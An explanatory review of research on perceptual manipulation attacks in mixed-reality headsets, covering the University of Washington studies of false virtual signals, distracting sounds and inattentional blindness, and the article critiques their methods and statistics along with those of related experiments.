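# Franziska Roesner on perceptual manipulation attacks in mixed reality

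## What a perceptual manipulation attack is

Mixed reality (MR) technology adds virtual images or sounds to a person's experience of their real surroundings, usually through a headset. A perceptual manipulation attack (PMA) uses such content to alter what the wearer perceives in order to influence their judgments or actions. Most malicious software targets a machine or its data, but a PMA targets the wearer's perception of their surroundings, such as a room or a road, and the machine may work perfectly well throughout.

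Much of the research comes from the University of Washington, where Franziska Roesner is a professor of computer science. She and Tadayoshi Kohno, who has since moved to Georgetown University, began working on the security of these devices in 2011, before Google announced its Glass headset. Kaiming Cheng, their doctoral student until 2025 and now a research scientist at Meta, was first author of the group's 2023 study, which exposed 21 people to misleading images and sounds.

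The field's terminology is unsettled. Roesner's group has often used "augmented reality" (AR) for roughly what others call MR. Virtual reality (VR) differs in that it replaces the surroundings with a simulated scene. This difference matters for the evidence because a person in VR expects everything in view to be artificial, whereas a person in MR has to tell the virtual from the real.

### How a headset builds the wearer's view

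Some MR devices have semi-transparent displays, so the wearer looks straight at the world and sees graphics on top of it. Engineers call this optical see-through. The alternative is digital passthrough. *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026), a study of how the technique impairs users' vision and movement, describes it as the dominant approach to high-fidelity MR. Passthrough headsets "block out light from the real world" (*Seeing the World through Digital Prisms*) and show the wearer video instead.

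Cameras on the front of the headset film the surroundings in stereo. Because they sit a few centimetres ahead of the eyes, software has to redraw each frame as it would look from the eyes' position. This step, called reprojection, requires an estimate of how far away things are. *Geometry Aware Passthrough Mitigates Cybersickness* (2025) compares a crude method, which treats the whole scene as a flat plane at one distance, with a method that estimates the scene's geometry and so improves the apparent position and size of objects. After reprojection, the headset combines the video with virtual content from its apps and shows the wearer the result.

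On an optical see-through display, some real light still reaches the eye from behind the graphics. In passthrough, a virtual object can block a real one completely because both are pixels in the same image. *Passthrough Rigidity* lists this among the technique's advantages, together with precise control of colour and brightness, and it is useful in a game or a design tool. But it also lets an app with permission only to add content draw a fake pedestrian crossing, cover a car or recolour a lamp. The wearer can't check the real scene without taking the headset off.

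The picture in a passthrough headset is inexact even when nobody is interfering with it. *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026) covers how these headsets degrade acuity, contrast and colour, and errors in reprojection can make the scene warp or "swim". Users are therefore accustomed to small errors in what they see.

### Where the idea came from

Roesner, Kohno and Molnar, in *Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality Systems* (2014), sorted the risks of AR by what the software is doing. Input is what a device takes in. For example, the text on a street sign might exploit a bug in a translation app that reads it. Data access covers what apps can learn, and leak, from cameras, microphones and location sensors. Output is what the device shows, plays or makes the wearer feel. They also classified the risks in each category by scale, from a single app to several apps on one device to several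 devices that communicate.

Perceptual manipulation falls under output, and a single app can cause it. Their examples were an incorrect speed limit laid over a real sign, a fake sign where none stands, and a deliberately wrong translation. They called these deception attacks and listed them separately from overload attacks, in which an app floods the wearer with bright flashes or loud noise. Two years later, Lebeck, Kohno and Roesner (2016) observed in *How to Safely Augment Reality* that researchers had still concentrated on input, meaning the private information that apps receive. They turned to output instead.

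Roesner explained why AR output is a concern in a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, *Who Is Thinking About Security and Privacy for Augmented Reality?* She wrote that AR stands apart because it lets technology "directly mediate a person's perception" of the physical world, which a phone or laptop does not. She asked readers to imagine a malicious app that hides oncoming cars from someone crossing the street, or makes people the wearer knows look like strangers.

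Those examples all involve a false or missing object. *Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (Baldassi, Kohno and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks that exploit how the senses work. Its contributors included neuroscientists from Meta Company, an AR headset maker unrelated to the present Meta. The senses adapt to whatever they have been receiving, so a headset that slightly shifted its colours for long enough could change how a soldier sees camouflage. In the McCollough effect, staring at certain images makes a person see colours in black-and-white patterns for hours or even months afterwards, and taking the headset off would not end it. In motion-induced blindness, a moving pattern makes a plainly visible object vanish from awareness for a while, so an attacker could hide the object without drawing anything over it.

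Baldassi and colleagues reasoned from existing psychology and ran no experiments with headsets. They said that such attacks had not yet appeared in practice. Their paper also helps clarify the limits of the concept. Flicker at 10 to 20 cycles a second can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and a headset could deliver it. This attack works through the eyes, but the physical harm doesn't depend on changing what the person thinks is there, so it is closer to the overload attacks of 2014.

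Cheng, Tian and colleagues, in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (2023), credit the term "perceptual manipulation attack" to Tseng, Khamis and colleagues' *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022). The exact phrase does not appear there. Tseng and colleagues write of "virtual-physical perceptual manipulations", a narrower set of techniques that alter how people perceive their own physical actions to nudge their movements. The best known is redirected walking, in which the software rotates the virtual scene too slowly for the person to notice. The person unknowingly corrects course and walks in a curve while believing they are walking straight ahead. Designers use it to fit a large virtual world into a small room.

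Tseng and colleagues held two workshops where they asked a total of eight researchers and designers to invent ways to use such techniques to cause physical harm in VR. The 19 resulting scenarios yielded two main classes of attack. In puppetry attacks, the software steers the user's body, for instance towards a stairway. In mismatching attacks, it exploits a difference between the virtual scene and the physical one, such as a virtual chair with no real chair behind it, a real window missing from the virtual scene, or a bystander who appears as an enemy in a fighting game. Mismatching attacks most closely resemble what Cheng and colleagues later tested, and they carry over easily to MR. Puppetry carries over less well to optical see-through displays, where people can see their own limbs.

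This evidence is thin, and Tseng and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Workshops show what informed people can imagine but don't measure how likely it is. The team also built two small demonstration apps, one to make a player miss a step and one to make a player knock a controller against the headset, but did not test them on participants because of the risk of injury.

### The definition and its neighbours

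Cheng and colleagues define PMAs as manipulating people's perceptions of the world through MR content "in order to influence users' judgments and following actions". The content changes a perception, which then changes a judgement or action. In their example, a driving app that people expect to show safety-critical information lays the wrong signal over a traffic sign. The driver might see a stop signal where the road has none, conclude that the car must stop, and slam on the brake. One step does not always lead to the next. A driver who notices that the signal floats slightly in front of its post may dismiss it as virtual. Another may believe it but still check the mirror before braking.

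Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A navigation arrow on the pavement is also MR content that changes what people see in order to influence where they walk, and nobody would call it an attack. The definition relies on the word "manipulating" to exclude such cases. Tseng and colleagues partly clarify the word by distinguishing whether the person knows about the manipulation, has consented to it, and can perceive it, and what its purpose is. Redirected walking in a game may be imperceptible and still be fine if the player agreed to it. The traffic sign seems to be an attack because it works against the driver's purposes and the driver never agreed to it.

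This distinguishes a PMA fairly cleanly from the theft of sensor data, which gives someone else information about the wearer but leaves the wearer's view of the world unchanged. The two can be combined, as in Tseng and colleagues' threat model, where the attacker reads the headset's cameras and motion sensors to learn where the walls are.

Clickjacking is closer to a PMA. It tricks people into clicking a sensitive button that belongs to another app, for example by making the button transparent or by showing it just before a click that the attacker can predict. It deceives people about the interface and leaves their surroundings unchanged. But Roesner, Kohno and Molnar already raised the possibility that an AR app could trick someone into interacting with a physical object instead of a virtual one, and it is hard to see why that should not count as a PMA.

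Dark patterns are interface designs that influence people's choices through effort and default settings, for instance by making a subscription difficult to cancel. The person usually still perceives everything correctly. Ramirez, Spivack and David-John (2024), in *Deceptive Patterns and Perceptual Risks in an Eye-Tracked Virtual Reality*, warn that the line between nudging and manipulation is "difficult to define, measure, and enforce". A dark pattern that made a real exit door look like a wall would also be a perceptual manipulation attack.

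Distraction is the hardest related category to separate from perceptual manipulation. A phone ringing in the next room can make a person lose count without creating any false belief. Yet Cheng and colleagues include virtual sounds and a card-counting task among their attacks, because MR content can keep people from noticing what is in front of them. This is defensible if failing to see something counts as a changed perception, and motion-induced blindness suggests that it should. But the category then includes both deception and mere interference, and results for one may not hold for the other.

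### Whether an attack needs an attacker

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that the driving app might show the wrong signal "maliciously or unintentionally", which conflicts with the intent implied by "in order to" in the definition. Baldassi and colleagues had also included unintentional cases, using quotation marks as a warning. Their "attackers" may be unintentional, and their "attacks" may come from a bug in a trusted app or from two apps that interact unexpectedly.

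Someone playing Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real places, might be hurt in traffic because the game absorbed their attention and they missed a car. Cheng and colleagues cite research on injuries and deaths among players, and they describe such cases as precursors of PMAs that are "not adversarial in nature". That seems right, since the game affected the player's perception but nobody wanted the player to miss the car. If the maker of another game placed creatures in the road so that players would step out after them, the same injury would be the result of an attack.

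A rendering fault can have the same effect as an attack. If a tracking error makes the driving app highlight the signal for the next lane instead of the correct one, the driver sees exactly what an attack victim would have seen and brakes just as hard. The driver is in the same danger whatever the cause, which is presumably why the abstract covers both. But the cause matters a great deal for defence, because an attacker can choose the moment and the victim, and can adapt once someone has found a way to block the attack.

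A PMA can consist entirely of true content, because the definition does not require falsehood. Suppose a headset correctly warns a driver that the car is over the speed limit, just as a child steps off the kerb. Baldassi and colleagues list the capture of attention by a sudden, conspicuous stimulus among their threats. The alert is therefore a PMA if somebody timed it to hide the child, and bad design if the timing was chance. It seems better to keep the word "attack" for cases in which someone intends the effect, and to treat accidents as evidence of what an attacker could bring about.

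### The traffic sign in a theory of deception

Teymourian, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that puts existing work in order), settle the matter of intent at the start. Deception, in the account they adopt, means intentional acts that foster a belief which the deceiver considers false. The faulty highlight is therefore out. They divide deception in MR into four strategies, which they take from earlier work on information warfare:

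- degradation, which buries or weakens information
- denial, which cuts off access to it
- corruption, which plants a false belief
- subversion, which changes how the victim interprets information

The false traffic signal looks like corruption, since its purpose is to create a false belief. It also covers the true signal with an overlay, which their list puts under denial. Since one attack can fit both classes, the classes are better for describing aspects of an attack than for sorting attacks into separate categories.

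Next comes a model of communication, borrowed from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which the headset is a transmitter and the wearer a receiver. The most information that can get through per second is

C = W log₂(1 + S / (N_A + N_E))

where W is bandwidth, S is the strength of the signal, N_A is noise from an attacker, and N_E is noise from the environment and from the system's own glitches. Only the sum of the two noises counts. If the signal is fifteen times as strong as the total noise, C is 4W. If the noise grows fivefold, C falls to 2W, whether the extra noise came from an attacker or from a faulty renderer. The equation thus bears out the point about rendering faults: the loss to the wearer is the same, and one has to look elsewhere for the difference.

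Noise is a poor description of a crisp, believable traffic signal, however. For corruption Teymourian and colleagues use a measure of mimicry, M = 1 − D, with

D = [K(XY) − min(K(X), K(Y))] / max(K(X), K(Y))

Here X is the attacker's message and Y the genuine one. They call K an editing function, but it is easiest to think of it as the length of the shortest description of a message. If X and Y are identical, describing both takes no more than describing one, so D is 0 and M is 1. If they have nothing in common, D is 1 and M is 0. A false signal in the driving app's usual style might differ from the true one only in colour, so M is close to 1 even though the meaning is the opposite. M measures how well a fake will pass as genuine, but not what happens once someone believes it.

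The framework includes questions about an attack's effects, each answered on a scale from low to high. Three concern perception, specifically how hard the attack makes it to pick out the relevant things, group them, and give them the right meaning. Four concern attention, specifically focusing on what matters, switching between tasks, keeping watch over time, and managing one's attention overall. For the false signal, reasonable answers would be "high" on meaning and "low" on nearly everything else, because the driver looks in the right place but misreads what is there.

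Teymourian and colleagues suggest scoring each answer from 1 to 3 and adding up the scores to find the attacks that most threaten perception and attention. With "low" on the other six questions, the false signal would score 9 out of a possible 21. A storm of flashing objects would score 21 if it rated "high" on every question. But the total measures how many mental processes an attack disturbs, not how much harm it does. A driver surrounded by flashing objects knows at once that something is wrong and can tear the headset off, while a driver who trusts the false signal brakes in front of a lorry. Teymourian and colleagues describe the framework as theoretical and call for controlled experiments to refine it.

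## What the 2023 experiment did and measured

To find out how people behave during a PMA, Cheng and colleagues had 21 people do three simple tasks at the University of Washington, each involving an ordinary computer monitor. While the participants worked, the researchers interfered with what they saw and heard through a headset.

### Participants and equipment

The participants did not know about the interference. The recruiting message said the researchers wanted to compare performance on tasks with and without an MR headset, and nobody mentioned security until the debriefing. The experiment needed a cover story, because people who expect false signals will look out for them. But this one also gave participants a reason to think anything in the headset was there to be tested or used.

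Only people with access to university buildings could take part during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the team recruited through its department's Slack channels and personal contacts. The 10 men and 11 women were between 20 and 28 years old, and most had a background in science or engineering. About 85% had some experience with AR, MR or VR. Some already knew the researchers, and Cheng and colleagues note that this could have made them trust what they saw more, or less if they knew that the group works on security. The team concedes that it should have asked about colour blindness because one task depended on telling red from green, although everyone's performance suggested that they could.

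Participants wore a Meta Quest 2 VR headset with a ZED Mini stereo camera taped to it, which let them see the real monitor through digital passthrough. A server controlled the monitor's display, recorded mouse clicks, and signaled the headset software when to add a virtual object. The software positioned the object using a QR code stuck to the monitor. The researchers could therefore place a virtual box in front of the monitor at a chosen moment and time the response.

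For two of the tasks, participants played three rounds. They learned the task without the headset, then played a benchmark round with the headset on and no virtual content, and finally played an attack round, in which manipulative content appeared on some levels. Any lag or blur from the taped-on camera also affected the benchmark round, so the camera alone can't explain why people did worse in the attack round. Nobody told participants what the virtual content was when it began to appear.

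### The reaction task

A red box on the monitor meant "wait", and a green box meant "click the mouse as quickly as possible". Each round had eight levels, and the box turned from red to green once per level. On four levels of the attack round, a virtual box appeared in front of the monitor for two seconds. The researchers made it partly transparent and slightly out of line with the real box, so that participants could still see the real one.

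The four attacks covered every combination of red and green for the real and virtual boxes. On level 2, a green virtual box appeared while the real one was still red (false green). On level 3, a green virtual box appeared just as the real one turned green (matching green). On level 5, a red virtual box appeared while the real one was red (matching red), and on level 6, a red virtual box appeared just as the real one turned green (false red). All participants faced the attacks in this order.

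| Condition | Level | Real box | Virtual box | Clicked while real box was red | Delayed, among valid clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False green | 2 | red | green | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Matching green | 3 | green | green | does not apply | 14 of 21 |
| Matching red | 5 | red | red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| False red | 6 | green | red | does not apply | 16 of 21 |
| Attack round, no attack | 1, 4, 7, 8 | red, then green | none | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
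| Benchmark round | 1 to 8 | red, then green | none | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

Most strikingly, 15 of the 21 participants wrongly clicked on red when the false green box appeared, though nobody had done so in the benchmark round. Practice, fatigue or the headset are unlikely to have caused that change by themselves.

Six people also clicked when the matching red box appeared and nothing in view was green. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the box surprised or distracted these participants, or that they were trying to compensate for earlier attacks. One participant said afterwards that he had learned from the matching green box to click whenever a virtual box appeared.

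This makes matching red a useful comparison for false green, though the researchers did not design it as one. In both cases the real box was red and a virtual box suddenly appeared, and the only visible difference was the virtual box's colour. If the sudden appearance of a box accounts for about six wrong clicks, the green colour accounts for about nine more. This estimate is rough because false green was the first virtual box anyone saw. By level 5, people had already seen two and might have become warier or picked up bad habits.

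The sample is also small. Cheng and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the result of one would depend on how many of the six were also among the fifteen. In an exact test for paired data, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large is about 0.4% if all six were among the fifteen, and about 8% if none were.

### Delayed clicks

The researchers also counted how many valid clicks were "delayed", meaning more than two standard deviations slower than the group's average in the benchmark round. A standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread around their average. To use invented figures, if the group averaged 400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, any valid click slower than 500 milliseconds would count as delayed.

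The paper's claim that 5% of benchmark clicks are delayed "by definition" isn't quite right. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 5% of results lie more than two standard deviations from the average, but half of those are unusually fast. Reaction times also tend to have a long tail of slow responses. The observed count, 10 of 168 or 6%, is a better baseline than any theoretical figure.

A threshold based on the group is also easier for slow people to exceed. In the invented example, someone who normally takes 480 milliseconds would exceed it after a slight hesitation, while someone who normally takes 330 could be delayed by 170 milliseconds without exceeding it. A few slow people could therefore account for the delayed clicks on many levels. The counts also don't show how long the delays were. Three participants took more than two seconds to respond to some attacks, by which time the virtual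 box had gone.

Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss. Matching green delayed 14 of 21 people and false red delayed 16. Most of those who avoided a wrong click at false green or matching red were slow to click when the real box turned green. These high rates of delay exclude the people who clicked too early, so they are weak evidence of which attack was worse.

Participants were also slower when no virtual box appeared. On the four levels of the attack round without an attack, 33 of 84 clicks (39%) were delayed. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a spill-over effect, with participants becoming more cautious after experiencing an attack.

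The pooled figure probably understates the spill-over because 21 of the 84 clicks come from level 1, before anyone had faced an attack. If people were as quick on that level as in the benchmark round, only about one of those 21 clicks was delayed. That leaves about 32 delayed clicks out of 63 on levels 4, 7 and 8, or roughly half. This fits the researchers' remark that nearly half of the participants slowed down significantly on level 4, with similar numbers on level 7.

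Cheng and colleagues ran the rounds in a fixed order, but practice can't explain why their participants slowed down, because it makes people faster. Boredom could explain a little of the slowing, but probably not a sixfold rise in delayed clicks after so few levels. *Investigating the Correlation Between Presence and Reaction Time in Mixed Reality* (Chandio, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which all participants also did the normal condition first. The researchers reasoned that practice would work against the slowing they expected to find, though they wrote that, in hindsight, counterbalancing (giving different participants the conditions in different orders) would have been more appropriate.

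### The memory task

In the second task, buttons on the monitor flashed in a sequence, and participants had to click them in the same order. Each level used a new, longer sequence. During two levels of the attack round, the headset's speakers played phone-like sounds, processed so that they seemed to come from somewhere in the room.

Twelve participants failed at level 4 in the attack round, compared with two in the benchmark round. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since an exact paired test gives a p-value below 0.015 whether or not the two who failed in the benchmark round were among the twelve. Most participants got past level 2 despite the sound there, perhaps because a two-item sequence is easy to remember.

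It is unclear which sound caused the failures at level 4. According to the method section, notification sounds played at level 2 and a ringtone at level 4. The results section first describes the same arrangement, but then attributes the failures at level 4 to the notification sounds and calls the ringtone at level 2 much less effective. Cheng's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Safer Augmented Reality* (2025), repeats the contradiction. The effect at level 4 holds either way, but even correct labels would not show which sound is more disruptive, because the two sounds accompanied sequences of different lengths.

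The result also does not show that virtual sound is worse than ordinary noise. A real phone ringing on the desk might have caused just as many failures, but the experiment did not test real sounds. As Cheng and colleagues point out, an MR attacker's advantage is timing. Sensors in the headset could help the attacker play the sound when the wearer is concentrating hardest.

### The attention task

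The last task was a version of a psychology experiment by Simons and Chabris, in which people counting basketball passes in a video often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that a demanding task can make people miss large, highly visible things they are not expecting.

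Cheng and colleagues showed participants 28 virtual playing cards, one per second, and asked them to count the red ones. After 15 seconds, the message "If you see this message, raise your hand immediately" appeared on the real monitor behind the cards. It then became harder to miss as the background changed from blue to black, the text and window grew to their maximum size, and finally the background flashed in different colours. The cards and the message overlapped for about 13 seconds.

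Only two of the 21 participants raised a hand when the message first appeared. Six did so at one of the later stages, and 13 only after the cards had gone. The experiment measured when people raised their hands. Some may have noticed earlier that the monitor had changed but kept counting because the researchers had asked them to count.

From the sixth participant onwards, the researchers advised people to stay aware of their real surroundings. Of the 16 who received this advice, 10 (63%) responded only after the cards had gone, compared with three of the first five (60%). The advice made little visible difference, but five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, because three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

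The greater weakness is that nobody did the task without the cards. Cheng and colleagues left out such a round because it would have given away the purpose of the study, but they could have used a separate group of people. Judging by research on the gorilla video, the cards probably did prevent people from responding. According to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, nearly everyone notices the gorilla when they have nothing else to do, while only 42% did in a representative condition with counting.

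The attention task shows that a known human weakness persists in a headset, but it gives no reason to think that MR makes the weakness worse. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that participants in the gorilla experiment, who watched an ordinary video, missed the unusual event 46% of the time. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop, with no screen involved, in which about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on a car's dashboard. The 62% who didn't notice the message until the virtual cards had gone is unremarkable beside these figures, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

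### Deception or interruption

Reaction times changed in the experiment, but the evidence that false perceptions changed them is weaker than Teymourian and colleagues suggest. They cite the experiment as a demonstration that PMAs "can manipulate user perceptions to affect reaction times".

The most informative comparison is between matching green and false red. In both cases, a virtual box appeared just as the real box turned green. Matching green delayed 14 people, only two fewer than false red. If false red slowed people by making them think the monitor was still red, matching green should have caused much less delay, and might even have helped. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from the interruption, because people needed a moment to deal with something unexpected. False red may still have caused longer delays that can't be seen from how many people passed the threshold. It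 also came last, when people were already cautious.

Virtual objects can slow people's reactions by being odd, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Chandio and colleagues asked 40 people wearing a HoloLens 2, an optical see-through headset, to make a tapping gesture in response to virtual objects. They reacted more slowly when the fruit and vegetables were blocky and untextured, or when a tilted cup filled with coffee in defiance of gravity. Cheng and colleagues' translucent, misaligned boxes were also odd, but the parallel is imperfect because the odd objects in Chandio and colleagues' study were the targets themselves.

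The false-green clicks are better evidence of deception because people did what the false signal was meant to make them do. But a wrong click doesn't show what the person believed. Some participants may have thought the monitor had turned green, while others may have reacted to the colour before forming any belief. Others may have seen that the box was separate from the monitor and assumed it counted, which would be reasonable in a study supposedly about headsets. One participant who hesitated at the false green box said she had wondered whether to follow it.

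In a later experiment, reported in *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) placed virtual obstacles in the path of 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro. Twenty-three walked around at least one obstacle, but only three had mistaken the obstacles for real objects. Counting detours alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how many people were deceived.

Cheng and colleagues explain that their benchmark round contained no virtual content, rather than harmless content, because a harmless app could take many forms, and some might influence perception by accident, as Pokémon Go did. They left the range of reactions to such apps to future experiments. No single harmless app could represent them all, but even one would have helped show how much of the slowing came from having any virtual object in view.

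Wang and colleagues also had no attack-free condition, reasoning that people obviously don't make detours on a clear path. The same reasoning works for clicks on a red box, which never happened in the benchmark round, but not for delays, because almost any new object might cause them.

Cheng and colleagues say that they do not aim to make causal or generalisable claims, and that their experiment doesn't account for the effects of order. They also tested only one hardware set-up. But they point out that their crude attacks affected people even though the virtual content did not always blend convincingly into the room, and that future attackers might do much better.

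*The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality* (Anspach, 2025) describes an experiment with some of the missing comparisons. Participants wearing a HoloLens 2 played a memory game that involved finding matching pairs among 16 face-down cards. When a player turned over a card, the headset displayed text beside it that was helpful, misleading, irrelevant or a mixture of these. A fifth condition had no text. Each person played under all five conditions in random order, and the analysis covered 16 people.

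Irrelevant text, which consisted of facts about platypuses, slowed people most. People took an average of 134 seconds to finish a game with it, compared with 91 seconds without text, a statistically significant difference. Misleading text did not significantly affect time, guesses or errors compared with no text. Anspach concludes that misleading text harms performance, but the differences were significant only in comparison with helpful text.

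These results fit the view that much of the harm comes from interruption, though 16 people could easily be too few to show a moderate effect of misleading text. The misleading labels were also wrong every time, and several players said they learned to ignore them. Cheng and colleagues' participants could not learn to ignore the false green box, because it appeared only once, without warning, when they had only an instant to respond.

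## How people explain what they see, and whether noticing protects them

When a headset shows a false stop signal over a traffic light, the driver may notice that something is odd, recognise the signal as virtual, suspect that somebody is trying to mislead them, and resist by ignoring the signal. A person can do any one of these without the others. For example, a driver may ignore the signal because they think it's a glitch, or brake by reflex even though they feel sure it's an attack.

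The clicks and delays in the 2023 experiment mostly show whether people resisted. To find out what they had noticed and believed, Cheng and colleagues encouraged participants to talk aloud during the tasks and interviewed them afterwards, before revealing the study's purpose. The team lost one recording, so the interview results cover 20 people.

### What the participants thought was happening

Fourteen of the 20 participants at first thought the virtual boxes and sounds were glitches. One, who played VR games, compared the experience to a game that "glitches out a little bit". Seven initially thought the sounds were real, and one of them wondered who was calling when the ringtone played. Fewer people mistook the boxes for real ones, although one participant clicked the false green box several times because "it should work".

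Nine people said they didn't know what the content was or how to respond to it, and nine said it distracted them from the task. These answers support the view that interruption caused much of the harm.

Some participants thought the content was there to help. One supposed the boxes were meant to improve his performance, and another wondered if the beeping was a hint. These guesses may be more dangerous than blaming a glitch, because a person who expects help has a reason to follow the content.

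Ten participants suspected that the odd events were a deliberate part of the study. One reasoned that competent researchers would have stopped the game "if it was going awry". Since 14 of the 20 participants gave the other explanation, at least four must have given both, perhaps because they changed their minds as more odd events occurred.

Two participants worked out the full purpose of the study, and one of them brought up the gorilla experiment unprompted. The attacks still affected them, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that suspecting an attack is not enough to protect people. They may be right, but they do not report when the two participants became suspicious. The card-counting task, which resembles the gorilla experiment, always came last. If that task revealed the study's purpose, the participants realized it too late to help them in the earlier tasks.

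### How people tried to cope

Eight participants tried to filter out the virtual content and concentrate on what was behind it. This can work even for someone who blames a glitch, because it doesn't require knowing where the content comes from. But it takes effort, as one participant remarked, which may partly explain why people were slower on later levels without an attack. If so, the defence also helps an attacker who only wants to slow someone down.

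Two people raised a hand and tried to swat the false green box away. Neither mentioned it in the interview, which suggests they did it by reflex.

Others tried to learn how the boxes behaved. One participant got used to the colour changes and felt that they took less time to deal with. Another, P18, made a mistake because of the pattern he learned. On level 3, a green virtual box appeared just as the real box turned green, and he concluded that he could click whenever he saw a virtual box. On level 5, he clicked when a red virtual box appeared, although the real box was still red. "Obviously, I wasn't supposed to," he said.

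P18 had noticed the virtual boxes and could tell them apart from the real one, but he mistakenly trusted their timing. The rule did not fit everything he had seen, because on level 2 the green virtual box had appeared while the real box was red. A single helpful signal was apparently enough to convince him. A patient attacker could exploit this by showing correct signals until the wearer relies on them and then showing a false one. Cheng and colleagues likewise expect attackers to change their methods over time to defeat people's adaptations.

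### Whether the cover story produced the innocent explanations

People trying out a headset at a university have much more reason to suspect glitches than criminals. The researchers encouraged the innocent explanation by asking participants, before the tasks, to speak up about any "buggy situation". Some of the scripted interview questions instead hinted that someone intended to mislead, by referring to "misleading content" before the debriefing. The numbers of participants who blamed glitches or suspected a deliberate test are therefore poor guides to what people would think at home or in a car.

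Cheng and colleagues accept that participants may have given them the benefit of the doubt. They reply that people who blamed glitches were still affected, and that users outside the laboratory may be just as slow to suspect an attacker, because glitches are common enough that an attack could be mistaken for one. The first point is sound, but it shows only that an innocent explanation does not protect people. The second is a prediction, so neither shows how often people would arrive at an innocent explanation in ordinary life.

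In *Just stop doing everything for now!*, Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that attacks were possible. They showed 20 participants slides defining common cyberattacks and told them to watch for unusual behaviour. The participants then worked in pairs, in separate rooms, each wearing a HoloLens 2. They turned paper shapes into shared virtual objects and assembled them into a picture of a rocket.

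In one round, trying to move a certain object moved a different one instead, an attack the researchers call click redirection. In the spatial occlusion round, an invisible barrier kept people from selecting objects at a distance, though they could still walk up and grab them. A third round had no attack, and the order of the rounds varied.

After each round, the researchers asked participants if they thought there had been a security compromise. For click redirection, 32% of the answers reported no attack. For spatial occlusion, 54% did, almost the same as the 53% for the round with no attack. (These percentages seem to count answers rather than people, since 54% of 20 is not a whole number.) About 30% reported an attack when there was none, because the headset had failed to detect their pinching gestures properly. Participants who expected attacks were ready to suspect one, but not good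 at telling when it was happening.

Participants also blamed themselves and each other. One unknowingly moved part of the rocket during click redirection, later found it out of place, and told their partner, who had not touched it, to "just stop doing everything for now". Another pointed out that when you work with someone else, either the attack or your partner could have caused a problem.

The spatial-occlusion round also shows that people can resist an attack they don't understand. Many participants got past the barrier by walking up to the objects, but only one later reported doing so. Resisting an attack without understanding it would be harder if there were no such easy workaround.

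The experiment does not fully resolve the objection about cover stories. The slides described attacks familiar from ordinary computers, which would not lead people to look for an invisible barrier in a room. Both attacks interfered with virtual objects rather than the wearer's view of the real surroundings, so they are closer to clickjacking than to a false traffic signal. But the results suggest that a general warning is not enough.

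People can imagine more relevant attacks when asked to. In *Towards Security and Privacy for Multi-User Augmented Reality* (2018), an earlier study from Roesner's group, Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues had 11 pairs of people use harmless HoloLens apps and then asked what might worry them about other users or untrusted apps. They suggested no particular harms, yet nine pairs raised deception. One participant would hide someone's car keys under a boring hologram. Another noted that a person might mistake a real open manhole for a fake one and fail to avoid it.

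Yet while using the apps, nine pairs had treated the holograms as real or as part of the room. One participant worried about tripping over virtual blocks. Another said, several minutes after taking the headset off, that a giant virtual sloth was still filling half the room. They were not necessarily deceived, since the HoloLens showed graphics only in a small part of the view and people could see the room directly. One participant wasn't worried about AR because "you can see the real world", a reassurance that is weaker in a passthrough headset.

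### Recognising virtual content without resisting it

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens after people recognise virtual content. They first held workshops where 12 researchers devised attacks, and sorted these into injection attacks, which add virtual objects to a scene, and overlay attacks, which change how real objects look. They then built four assistant apps, each with a hidden attack. The 26 participants wore an Apple Vision Pro and were told that they were evaluating the apps.

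The first app helped people assemble toy blocks. The researchers placed three virtual copies among the real blocks, and touching a copy made it vanish and started a ten-second advertisement. All 26 participants touched at least one copy, so the paper reports a 100% success rate, but that figure includes touches made out of curiosity or to check whether a block was real. The copies deceived 22 people (85%), 15 of them more than once.

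Participants in the experiment generally found touch a more reliable test of reality than sight. In this attack, however, the attacker wanted people to touch the block, so someone who suspected it was virtual and reached out to check still got the advertisement.

In the second app, people tidied a desk on which virtual decorations disguised three real objects. Virtual flowers made a rubbish bin look like a flowerpot, and 22 people gave up on the part of the task that needed the bin. Seventeen gave up on a water cup that appeared to hold pens, but only seven on a file tray disguised as a fruit basket. Most people spotted the virtual fruit and worked out that a container was underneath.

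With the bin, recognising that the decoration was virtual did not tell participants what was real, and sometimes made things worse. Eleven participants could tell that the flowers were virtual, but assumed that the whole flowerpot was virtual too and never looked for a real object there. Another participant still saw a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was fake.

The third app was a shopping assistant. People chose between pairs of physically identical T-shirts, notebooks and canvas bags, and the headset displayed a different design on each item. For example, the more expensive T-shirt had a Nike logo and the cheaper one had an "Abibas" logo. The researchers judged that the overlays influenced the choices of 22 or 23 of the 26 participants, depending on the product. Many knew the designs were virtual. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost".

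This evidence is weaker than it looks. The purchases were hypothetical and the products differed in little besides design and price, so participants may have treated the exercise as a question about which design they liked. Wang and colleagues also counted a choice as influenced if the person's stated reasons referred to the overlay, so the figure isn't just the number who picked the more expensive product. For the T-shirts, 19 people favoured the Nike version because of its logo.

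The fourth app guided people between the other tasks and put a virtual wet-floor sign, folding table and stack of boxes in their way. Twenty of the 23 people who made a detour knew the obstacles were virtual. Some of them said detouring was little trouble, and others said they had avoided the obstacles without thinking. One worried that an obstacle "might be hiding something real underneath".

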